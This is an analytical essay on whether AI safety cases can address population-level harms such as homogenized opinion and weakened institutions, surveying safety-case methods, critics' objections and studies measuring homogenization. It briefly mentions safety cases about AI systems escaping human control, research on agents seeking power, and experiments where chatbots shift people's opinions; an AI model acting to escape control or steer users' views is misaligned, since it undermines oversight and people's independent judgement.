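# Population-level harms from AI and the limits of system-level safety cases

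## What is a safety case, and what counts as a population-level harm?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore platforms, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or license one. Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), they spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that fixed design rules made developers assess safety thoroughly. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

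A population-level harm is a property of a group or a society that nobody could find by inspecting one person or one output of a system. For example, opinion across a country might become more uniform, or a public institution might become unable to do its job. Critics doubt that a safety case can cover harms like these.

### The definition and its parts

Much of the writing on AI safety cases borrows its definition from British defence procurement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which sets terms for military suppliers, defines a safety case as a clear, structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that gives readers sound and convincing grounds to think a piece of equipment or a service is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The standard's 2007 issue uses almost the same wording.

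The main parts of a safety case are claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), describe a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, and evidence as an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. The top claim is usually too broad for any test to settle, so the writer splits it into narrower ones. Inge, Gardner and Brooking, in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (2024), start from a claim that a piece of equipment is acceptably safe to operate within defined limits and split it into four: the design is safe, people have identified and are managing the hazards, the crew can operate and maintain the equipment safely, and the management system ensures safe practices.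 The splitting continues until each claim is narrow enough for tangible evidence, such as a test certificate or a maintenance manual, to support it.

Beginners often gather plenty of evidence but neglect the argument. The guidance to the UK Military Aviation Authority's rule on *Air System Safety Cases* says that evidence without argument is "unexplained and therefore meaningless", however much of it there is. Buhl and colleagues add that the conclusion has to be about an outcome. To make a safety case, a developer that has followed the best available testing procedure must still explain why doing so leaves the risk low enough. The reader should presume the system unsafe until the developer shows otherwise with a convincing argument.

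A safety case holds only within its context, which consists of the "given application" and the "given environment". Under the aviation rule, two operators who fly the same type of military aircraft for different purposes each need their own case, even where they share most of the evidence. The context for a general-purpose AI model is much looser. Buhl and colleagues expect it often to be widespread deployment, in which many people use the model in open-ended ways, and they specify it mainly by who can get access and how.

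The system boundary separates what a safety case covers from what it assumes. It need not follow the physical edge of a machine, since the Ministry of Defence defines a system as a combination of elements "with defined boundaries" and lets those elements include people, procedures and data as well as equipment. Under the 2007 issue, the contractor chose the boundary in agreement with the official responsible for the system's safety. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the ministry's guidance on safety in procurement, suggests handling what lies outside the boundary by arguing that system A is safe given that system B is in a certain configuration. The 2007 issue also required the contractor to log hazards beyond its control and notify the responsible official. Each entry stayed open until that official, or whoever owned the hazard, confirmed that the risk was low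 enough.

British defence practice sorts risks into bands by combining likelihood and severity. Officials accept an "unacceptable" risk only in exceptional circumstances. They accept a "tolerable" risk if it is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A "broadly acceptable" risk is so small that nobody has to demonstrate that it is as low as reasonably practicable. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) lists, among the purposes of a safety case, documenting that all identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. These definitions don't specify where the boundaries between bands lie. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues treat that as a normative question that depends on a system's benefits as well as its dangers, and they assume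 that someone has answered it before the safety case begins.

Finally, defeaters are reasons to doubt a claim, or a step in its argument, that the author must answer. If a developer claims that a model cannot write working malware because it failed a test, a possible defeater is that the testers prompted it poorly. The defence standard uses a similar concept, "counter-evidence", which is evidence with the potential to refute a safety claim. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to use engineering methods that can detect it.

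### The inability argument

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that the model cannot do a particular harm, even with every safeguard switched off, so the risk from that harm is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues worked out this "inability argument" for cyberattacks.

Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists the easiest ways the model could do damage, specifying an attacker, a method and a target for each. One example is a technical non-expert who, with the model's help, finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. If the model cannot enable the easy scenarios, it probably cannot enable hard ones either. The developer then replaces each scenario with tasks it can set in a laboratory,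 such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weakened system to find a hidden token. The argument ultimately rests on test results, for instance that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on a suite of vulnerability-discovery tasks.

Each step down relies on an assumption, which the template records as a side-claim. For example, splitting cyber risk into scenarios is sound only if the list of scenarios is complete, and substituting a laboratory task for a real attack is sound only if the task resembles the attack. Defeaters usually challenge one of these side-claims.

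Novel attacks fit the scheme less well, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For these, the template relies on a promise to monitor, revise the case when something new turns up, and respond effectively. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, object that this part attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument connecting them. The objection is fair, given how much weight the aviation authority puts on the argument.

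For the models of 2024, developers mostly relied on the argument that a model lacked the dangerous capability ("inability"). For a model that has the capability, Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives: that the safeguards hold ("control"), or that the model will behave well although it could do otherwise ("trustworthiness"). All three arguments concern what a model can or will do.

These sketches address catastrophic harms. In Buhl and colleagues' example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They chose catastrophic risk because developers' own safety policies concentrate on it, and they note that safety cases could address other risks too. Their definition of catastrophe also includes enormous economic damage and "significant adverse disruption to the social and political order", but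 their threshold counts only deaths. Goemans and colleagues allow for other harms by saying that a complete case would need to claim both that the developer has found every major area of risk and that risks acceptable individually do not add up to an unacceptable total. They expect developers to rely on outside assessors, including governments, to support both claims. Their template develops only the cyber part of the argument.

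### Aggregate, emergent and structural harm

A population can be harmed in at least three ways, and the way it is harmed determines how much of the safety-case method described above still applies. The examples below are invented to illustrate each one.

Aggregate harm is many individual harms added up. If an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines in one conversation in a million, and people hold 100 million conversations with it each week, about 100 people a week receive dangerous advice. Each harm comes from a bad answer to a particular person, and an investigator could in principle find both. Ordinary safety methods can handle much of this problem. An evaluator can estimate the error rate, multiply it by use, and compare the result with a limit. The limit would have to count harm over a period, since a threshold like the one above, which applies to a single event with 1,000 deaths,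 would miss 1,000 deaths that came one at a time.

Emergent harm arises from interactions among people, systems and institutions, and it is more than the sum of individual harms. In the clearest cases it exists only in the distribution across people. Suppose a town asks 1,000 residents what to do with an empty site. Without AI help, they would propose 40 different ideas, each with equal support. With the same assistant helping all of them, they propose five, again with equal support. The chance that two residents picked at random have proposed the same idea is roughly the sum of the squared shares, Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of residents behind idea i. That chance rises from 40 × (1/40)², or 2.5 per cent, to 20 per cent. Every proposal may be better written and better reasoned than its author would have managed alone, but the town has still lost 35 ideas, and the loss cannot be seen in any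 single proposal. This is homogenization, a fall in the variety of views, styles or decisions across a population. How much of it AI systems actually cause has to be measured.

Engineers are familiar with emergence. Inge and colleagues call safety an emergent property because a warship's components must each be safe and also work together without interfering dangerously with one another. A naval architect can list those components and draw a boundary around them, but a list of the assistant's components would leave out the residents of the town.

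Structural harm is damage to an institution people depend on. For example, readers of a local newspaper might start asking an AI assistant what the council decided last night. The answers are accurate, partly because the assistant draws on the paper's own reports. Subscriptions fall, and after some years the paper closes. Withdrawing the assistant would not bring it back. Nobody attends council meetings to report on them any more, so residents who never used an AI system are as badly informed as everyone else. This is a spillover, an effect that a system's users pass on to non-users.

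The categories overlap. For example, a town without a newspaper may well end up with a narrower range of opinion too. The categories are useful mainly for separating harms that consist of bad outputs from harms that do not.

### Where the definition comes under strain

Emergent and structural harms sit awkwardly with the defence definition, for reasons that already show in the town and the newspaper.

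In both examples, the assistant does what its makers intended, and no single output is faulty. Safety analysis usually looks for a failure mode, which the Ministry of Defence defines as "an unintended behaviour", and traces how it could lead to an accident. The standard also requires contractors to consider "the undesired impacts of normal functions", and an accompanying note warns that a normal function in a new setting can lead to emergent hazardous behaviour. But the 2023 text defines harm as death, injury, psychological injury or damage to health, which doesn't cover a narrower spread of opinion. The definition has changed over time, and the 2007 version also included damage to property and the environment.

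The harm is also slow. Most proposed AI safety cases support a decision to deploy and rely on tests that a developer can run beforehand. A newspaper takes years to fail, by which time the provider (the company that develops a model and makes it available) may have replaced the model several times. Feakins and colleagues point out that in established practice a safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning, so it can include evidence that arrives late. But it still covers only one system, and the newspaper's decline may span the lifetimes of five systems.

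Other causes also contribute to these harms. The newspaper was losing advertisers to the web before any assistant appeared, and the residents went to the same schools, follow the same feeds, and also consult rival companies' assistants. A safety case takes the environment as given and is used to assess whether the system is safe within it, but here the environment itself is harmed, and the system is one of several things changing it. Defence engineers use the term "system of systems" for interdependent systems that may be under different authorities. Under ASEMS, the authority responsible for the larger system should satisfy itself that each piece of equipment within it is safe enough, but the newspaper's town has no such authority.

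Can a provider make a safety case that its deployed systems, taken together, have an acceptable effect on a population's opinions and institutions? If so, what should it claim, and what evidence would be enough to support the claim?

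## Why do critics say these harms fall outside a system-level case?

Some critics are experts on safety cases, including researchers at the University of York, whose Centre for Assuring Autonomy studies how to show that autonomous systems are safe. In *AI Safety*, two York safety engineers, Habli and McDermid (2024), asked whether their profession could realistically take on AI's moral, social and economic harms. The following year they joined a larger York group, which included a philosopher, a lawyer and a sociologist, in writing *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025). *Risk of What?*, a draft manuscript, argues that safety engineers should extend their work on AI to psychological harm but no further.

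### The York argument

Fearnley and colleagues argue against including "systemic harms" in a system-level case. They use the term for damage that reaches beyond individuals to whole communities, social structures or ecosystems, such as racial bias in access to healthcare, the spread of misinformation and the erosion of democratic norms. The category covers emergent and structural harms, like those in the town and newspaper examples. It also covers discrimination, which an investigator can sometimes trace to particular decisions.

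The critics' main objection is practical. Safety engineers identify risks, analyse their likelihood and severity, and evaluate whether the result is acceptable. Fearnley and colleagues think this procedure fails for harms that are indirect, slow to appear, and dependent on politics, culture and the economy. They don't work through a case, but the closure of a local newspaper illustrates the problem. A provider's staff might never think to list it as a hazard of an assistant answering questions about the council. An analyst who did list it would need a probability that depends on advertising rates, the paper's owners and how many residents start using the assistant. Even with that probability, an evaluator would have no limit to compare it with, because no authority has said how many newspaper closures are acceptable.

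Fearnley and colleagues also draw on Hutiri and colleagues, who catalogued the harms of speech generators in 2024. On their account, some risks are, in a sense, "non-testable" because they are so broad and take so long to unfold that testers cannot identify them directly from a model's outputs.

Fearnley and colleagues at York also worry that if safety covered systemic harms, engineers would have to guard against every undesirable outcome, and the word "safety" would stop meaning anything definite. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that governments had stretched the word to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers.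 The York group doesn't deny that systemic harms are real or serious, but assigns them to "ethical AI", a broader category that includes safe AI.

### Psychological harm and the bow-tie

Fearnley and colleagues choose psychological harm partly because legislators have already accepted it as a harm from social media. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, for instance, defines harm as "physical or psychological". Psychologists also have established ways of measuring distress that a risk assessor can use. The York definition ranges from passing frustration to mental illness. A system that causes some distress could still count as safe, provided the risk is acceptable.

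They draw a bow-tie diagram to show how existing methods could cope. The analyst writes an undesired event in the middle, here toxic output from a chatbot. Causes, such as developers failing to monitor the system, go on the left, and the consequences, minor and major psychological harm, go on the right. Preventive measures, such as more adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), go between the causes and the event. Measures to limit the damage, such as a cap on how much people can interact with the chatbot, go between the event and the consequences. More elaborate versions also record what could make each measure fail.

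The diagram suits toxic output because a toxic output happens at a definite moment in one conversation, and the developer controls many of the measures against it. A gradual narrowing of opinion has no such moment, so an analyst would have to choose a threshold. For the town and its empty site, the analyst could write "the chance that two residents propose the same idea passes 10 per cent" in the middle of the diagram, but would first have to explain why the threshold is 10 per cent rather than 15.

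Some of the York group's own examples don't fit the diagram well either. One is Dora, an AI system that holds clinical consultations with NHS patients by telephone. According to a study of Dora, if it handled all the easy cases, clinicians might see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner. This could happen even if Dora worked properly and no call contained anything toxic. The harm would come from how work was redistributed within the health service, so it looks like a small-scale structural harm.

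The York line is even harder to defend when a system has many users. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant with 100 million users raises the share of them who are depressed from 5 to 5.1 per cent. That means 100,000 more depressed people, but no clinician could identify them among the 5.1 million. The harm would be visible only in statistics, might take years to appear, and would be mixed up with the effects of unemployment and the cost of living. The York group's evidence on social media is similar, as it includes research suggesting that screen time may *partly* explain a rise in self-harm among adolescents. If partial attribution across a population is good enough for social media, it cannot be a reason to exclude systemic harms.

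The York group could reply that each of those 100,000 people suffers, and that nearly everyone agrees depression is bad. Nobody in the town with five ideas suffers in that way. This difference is real, but it concerns whether people agree on what counts as harm, and does little to show that one kind of harm is easier to trace than the other.

### How wide should "safety" be?

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025), both members of the York group, also describe how the word's meaning broadened. They draw on the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that concepts to do with harm tend to expand. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. It now includes unintentional acts ("vertical" creep, towards milder cases) and the shunning of colleagues at work ("horizontal" creep, towards new kinds of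 cases).

Their baseline for safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property and the environment. By that standard, concern for users' emotional wellbeing is vertical creep, and concern about systemic injustice or human extinction is horizontal creep. They explicitly decline to judge whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but they list drawbacks, including feuds within the field, and benefits, including a fuller view of how risks interact.

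Fearnley and Habli's account poses a problem for anyone who objects to any expansion of the harms that safety cases cover. The York group's own proposal expands them, and so do the safety cases that researchers now write about AI systems escaping human control, since the baseline did not include extinction. Fearnley and Habli suggest that this trend could improve safety cases by pushing developers to say which harms they have considered, for whom, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Their examples of harms to cover include the spread of misinformation, which *Risk of What?* had counted among the systemic harms.

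In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a much wider definition. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers bias, loss of privacy and distortions of democracy as well as terrorism and runaway machines. They reject limiting the field to what safety engineers' methods can handle, because that would exclude much existing work, including the theoretical question of whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power. It would also let companies profess a commitment to safety while ignoring research that engineers don't do.

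The argument is convincing about how to organise a research field, but a field can reasonably study a harm that nobody yet knows how to put into a safety case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that safety research largely takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that, with enough information, people could measure whether it has happened. They leave many questions of power and legitimacy outside the field. Some complaints about weakened institutions are about legitimacy, so part of the problem falls outside even the widest definition of the field.

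In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, rather than the workplace regulator, enforces the law against discrimination at work. Albergotti's comparison with the workplace regulator is a good reason to divide the work between agencies, but it doesn't show that structured argument and evidence can't address discrimination. The York engineers seem to agree in practice. Habli and McDermid helped write a 2024 template for arguing that an autonomous system meets ethical principles, and Habli's later BIG argument for AI safety cases comes from the same group. If a provider could make such an argument, it could do so under any name.

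### The objection as four premises

None of the critics sets out the argument formally, but their practical objections can be reduced to four premises. They use each one to challenge something that a safety case needs.

- **No boundary.** Nobody can say where the system stops and society begins, so there is no "given environment" within which to call it safe.
- **No attribution.** Too many other causes contribute to the harm for anyone to connect it to one system or one provider.
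- **No test.** No evidence that a developer can collect would show that the harm will not occur.
- **No agreed acceptable level.** Even with perfect evidence, nobody could say whether the result was safe enough.

A safety case fails if it misses any of these requirements, so the critics need only one premise to be true. But each premise can mean either that a requirement is impossible to meet or that nobody has met it yet, and the critics' evidence mostly supports the second, weaker claim.

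### Where to draw the line, and how to share the blame

There is good evidence that system boundaries are unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, lists the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. Risk-management standards tell an organisation to settle its role, for example as a developer, provider or customer. But with frontier AI, one company may hold several roles, and others may adapt the same model for use in many sectors. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on drawing boundaries around such systems and no standard way to list their dependencies. However, they are mainly concerned with which company in the supply chain is responsible for which component, and settling that would still leave open whether anyone is responsible for the town's lost ideas.

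Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more basic argument, in *AI safety is not a model property*, that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email, and that the malicious part is the web page it links to. The model never sees that page, so the only way to make it refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They say that the essay is mainly about misuse and that the argument applies less strongly to other failures. This is a strong objection to a safety case about a model alone, but safety cases have always specified a setting, so the natural response is to draw a larger boundary around the system.

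That response is possible because engineers choose their boundaries, as defence contractors did under the 2007 rules. Engineers can also be responsible for harm to things outside the boundary. Fearnley and colleagues accept pollution and ecological damage as proper concerns of safety assessment, particularly in transport and energy. A power station's engineers, for example, have to consider what they discharge into a river, even though the river isn't part of the station. Much environmental damage is also cumulative. One power station's carbon dioxide makes very little difference to the climate, and the damage comes from total emissions. The York group cites the inclusion of environmental damage as a success, achieved by working with outside specialists, and proposes to bring in mental health professionals in the same way. These examples show that an open environment or a shared cause has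 not been enough to exclude a harm from safety assessment, though they don't show that safety cases have dealt well with cumulative damage.

By the same reasoning, a provider could draw its boundary around everything it has deployed and treat the town as the surrounding environment, like the river. But it would then have to make assumptions about the other providers. Suppose the residents divide evenly among three rival assistants, each of which steers its users evenly towards five ideas. If the three sets of ideas don't overlap, the town has 15 ideas left, and the chance that two random residents propose the same one is 6.7 per cent. If all three assistants favour the same five ideas, the chance is 20 per cent. A provider couldn't tell these cases apart by looking only at its own users, who are spread evenly across five ideas in both.

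The example can also test the premise about attribution. In the town where all three assistants favour the same five ideas, the chance of a match is 20 per cent. If one assistant is removed and its users go back to spreading themselves evenly over the original 40 ideas, which include those five, the chance falls to about 10.3 per cent. This makes that provider responsible for 9.7 points. But the same calculation gives 9.7 points for each of its rivals, and the three figures add up to about 29 points, although the total rise from the original 2.5 per cent was only 17.5 points. If the town instead starts with no assistants and one is introduced, the chance rises from 2.5 to 4.4 per cent, and the provider now seems responsible for 1.9 points.

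So attribution is possible, because each provider made the town more uniform on either calculation. But each provider's share of the effect depends on what is compared with what, and in practice companies choose the comparison themselves. Many developers report "marginal risk", the risk a model adds relative to some baseline, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this approach for deciding whether to release models openly. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which every release looks harmless next to the last one while the total risk climbs. In the town, a provider that launched the third assistant could truthfully report that its product was no more uniform than the two already there.

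Even dividing these harms up fairly would not settle who should pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers morally should bear some of the burden that harmful uses of AI place on society, such as everyone having to learn that a realistic video may be fake. They also think the law has no way to make developers do so.

### What to test, and against what limit

The claim that these harms are untestable is partly wrong. Before release, the provider could ask its assistant about the empty site 1,000 times, in the different ways residents might ask, and count the different ideas in the answers. This test of outputs would catch the narrowing, but it would not show how many residents would use the assistant, how many would accept its suggestions, or whether a public meeting would bring back some of the lost ideas.

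For other harms, even a large sample of outputs would be little help. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information was 50 times as powerful as false information in making people hesitate over vaccines. A propagandist can add misleading context to an AI model's accurate summaries of real news stories, so a tester checking those summaries for accuracy would pass every one. Likewise, no sample of the assistant's answers about the council would contain the newspaper's accounts.

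Ziosi and colleagues describe a general gap between what evaluators measure and what happens in the world. Most tests examine one model in isolation, and few involve representative numbers of people. Many harms emerge only after companies build models into products that large numbers of people use, so evidence about them has to come after release. Ziosi and colleagues sort this evidence into three kinds: where companies have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents or wider social effects follow. Developers disclose little about the first two. Incident reporting is mostly voluntary, and incident databases don't share a common format.

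A safety case can legitimately rely on evidence from after release, as the cyber template described earlier does for attacks that nobody has yet imagined. But this works only if someone notices the harm in time to reverse it. Subscription figures might give several years' warning that the newspaper was in trouble, but its closure would come too late to be useful evidence. Ziosi and colleagues also leave open whether safety cases are the right instrument for risks that are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, since a reassuring document might create a false sense of safety. A provider that reported only on the harms it could measure would risk creating one.

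The premise that nobody agrees on an acceptable level of harm is the hardest to answer. Some established industries set very precise limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues consider such thresholds a poor way to capture harms that a model's performance does not reveal.

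The usual reply, which is correct, is that acceptable levels of risk are always a matter of judgement. Fearnley and Habli say that no universal standard exists, and that criteria differ between industries and rest on value judgements. The lack of a number for homogenized opinion therefore doesn't prove that one couldn't be set. But aviation regulators had an advantage, because almost everyone wants fewer crashes. Fearnley and colleagues observe that physical harm gives regulators an uncontroversial and politically neutral target. People don't agree in this way about how varied a society's opinions should be, so a company that chose its own limit would be making a political decision on everyone's behalf.

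An overall judgement would also have to weigh societal harms together with other kinds of harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI risks range from financial loss and physical injury to rights violations and the erosion of trust, and that these may have no common scale. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, or whether a large enough reduction in another risk could compensate.

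### What a defender has to supply

The boundary premise is wrong, because a provider can choose a boundary and take responsibility for what crosses it. The other three premises are partly right. Providers can show that they contributed to a harm, but there is no agreed way to work out each one's share. They can test some things before release, but the decisive evidence comes from the population afterwards. Society could set an acceptable level for these harms but has not.

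Someone who wants to defend a provider-level case therefore has to supply several things:

- a boundary that takes in everything the provider has deployed, with its assumptions about rival systems written down;
- a counterfactual, fixed in advance, and a rule for sharing out harms that several providers cause together;
- measurements of the population itself, frequent enough to give warning while the damage is still reversible;
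- a limit, and an account of who set it and with what authority.

A provider could produce the first of these largely on its own. The rule for sharing and the measurements need cooperation because, in the town example, no company can tell from its own users whether its rivals favour the same five ideas. Someone outside the company has to set the limit, and no institution currently has that job.

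## What has been measured of homogenized opinion and weakened institutions?

Critics of a provider-level case most often name two harms, homogenized opinion and weakened institutions. Researchers have measured homogenization many times, though mostly in texts, and weakened institutions much less. The worry about homogenization goes back to at least 2024, when Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in *Science Advances* that generative AI "enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content". The town with the empty site has the same problem, since each contributor gains while the collection shrinks. Later researchers have asked how large the narrowing is, whether rival companies' models cause it in the same direction, and whether people's opinions narrow along with their prose.

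### How to measure variety

For opinions on a numerical scale, the usual measure is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose 700 people rate a policy from 1 to 7. If 100 people choose each number, the variance is 4. If half choose 1 and half choose 7, the variance rises to 9, even though people now hold only two positions instead of seven. A higher variance can therefore mean that a population is more polarized, not that its opinions are more diverse.

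For texts, researchers usually run each one through a model that turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two texts is close to 1 if their lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The average over all pairs measures how similar the texts in the group are. This average is variance in another form. If every list is scaled to length 1 and m is the average of the lists, then the mean similarity over all pairs, counting each text's pairing with itself, is |m|², and the variance is 1 − |m|².

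Researchers can also sort answers by the position they take and count the positions. A plain count gives an idea with one supporter the same weight as an idea with a thousand, so an "effective number", which accounts for each idea's share of support, is better. One version is the inverse of the sum of squared shares, which is 5 for the town with five equally popular ideas. Another is the exponential of the entropy, −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of idea i, and it also gives 5. If one idea has 80 per cent of the support and four others have 5 per cent each, the two versions give 1.5 and 2.2, while a plain count still gives 5.

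Different measures of variety can rank the same sets of texts in opposite orders. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times per model and topic. By the average similarity of each model's answers, "time" was the least varied topic. By the number of directions in which the answers' embeddings spread out, it was among the most varied. Four in five answers compared time to a river, which made the answers similar, but the small differences between them pointed in many directions. A provider that promised to keep variety above a minimum would have to specify the measure.

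### How alike are rival models?

The best-known evidence that AI models converge is in *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. They reported 25 of the models in detail. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced the same sentence word for word.

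How alarming this is depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they say this only indicates the scale, because those answers respond to different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the answers of 43 of the models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. So there is still some convergence, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

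Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that keep doing it may be copying us. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests through a crowdsourcing site, but abandoned the data because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Anyone who wants a baseline from before AI will increasingly run into this problem.

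Providers can reduce the convergence somewhat by adding instructions to users' requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, cut the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

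Similarity between rivals matters for blame because it affects what would happen if one provider disappeared. The earlier calculation assumed that residents who lost their assistant would go back to thinking for themselves, but they might switch to a rival instead. If all three assistants favour the same five ideas, the chance that two residents propose the same one stays at 20 per cent after one provider leaves. Each provider could then truthfully say that the town would be just as uniform without it, even though this is the case in which the providers together do the most damage. If the three favour entirely different ideas, losing one leaves ten ideas instead of 15, and the chance rises from 6.7 to 10 per cent, so the missing provider had been adding variety.

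Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that, on average, about eight different models had produced them. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the figure would be one if every model had its own distinct style and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, so real assistants fall somewhere between these cases.

### What people write with AI help

Tests of models alone leave out the user, who may reject the suggestion. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short English texts describing a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. In each country, a randomly chosen group saw autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity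 between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Essays also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among the Indians and 0.33 among the Americans.

With AI suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved further towards unaided American writing than the Americans' writing moved towards unaided Indian writing. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess the writer's country, and its accuracy fell from 90.6 per cent on unaided essays to 83.5 per cent on aided ones. On the leave emails alone it fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, although an email about leave is less likely than an essay about food to name a dish that reveals the writer's country. This suggests that the AI changed how people wrote as well as what they mentioned. The evidence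 that it changed people's choices is weaker. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and sushi appeared in three Indian essays with AI and none without.

The main significance test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays, so it overstates how certain the result is. The classifier results don't depend on counting pairs, and they support the same conclusion.

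*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Essays that took neither side were 68.9 per cent more common among heavy users of the chatbot than among people without one. This is the most quoted result, but participants with access chose how much to use the chatbot. Of the 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with it, and their essays were much like the control group's. People without a strong view about money may have been the most willing to let the chatbot write their essay.

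Abdulhai and colleagues' other experiment has a better counterfactual. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models, so each student's own revision showed what would have happened without AI. The students made small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes, in much the same direction as one another, even when told only to fix the grammar. In one example, the AI revision of a student's "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" removed "perhaps" and added a condition the student hadn't written. But no student saw these edits, so the experiment can't show how many people would accept.

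### Do opinions move too?

People can accept a sentence without believing it. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was.

Other experiments have measured opinions directly. Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted their own views towards the model's. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite a controlled study of debates in which GPT-4, personalized to its opponent, was highly persuasive compared with human debaters. In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 per cent of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 31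 per cent after a balanced chatbot and 33 per cent after one that agreed with them.

These results show that AI can change an individual's mind, but not that it reduces the variety of opinion in a population. If a town were evenly split on a question, and 59 per cent of each side switched after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, the town would still be evenly split. Variety falls when opinions shift in the same direction, as they might if everyone talked to an assistant with the same leaning.

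Experiments on groups have found that AI increases variety. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared online discussions among people with discussions that AI agents joined. The average similarity between the human participants' posts was 0.40 without agents and about 0.30 with them. Without agents, people talked mostly about common themes such as Friendsgiving and football, while with agents they also brought up games, films and other holidays. In the same study, discussions generated entirely by AI were less varied than human ones. So human conversation can become more varied even when AI's own text is less varied, at least when the AI is another participant and doesn't draft people's words.

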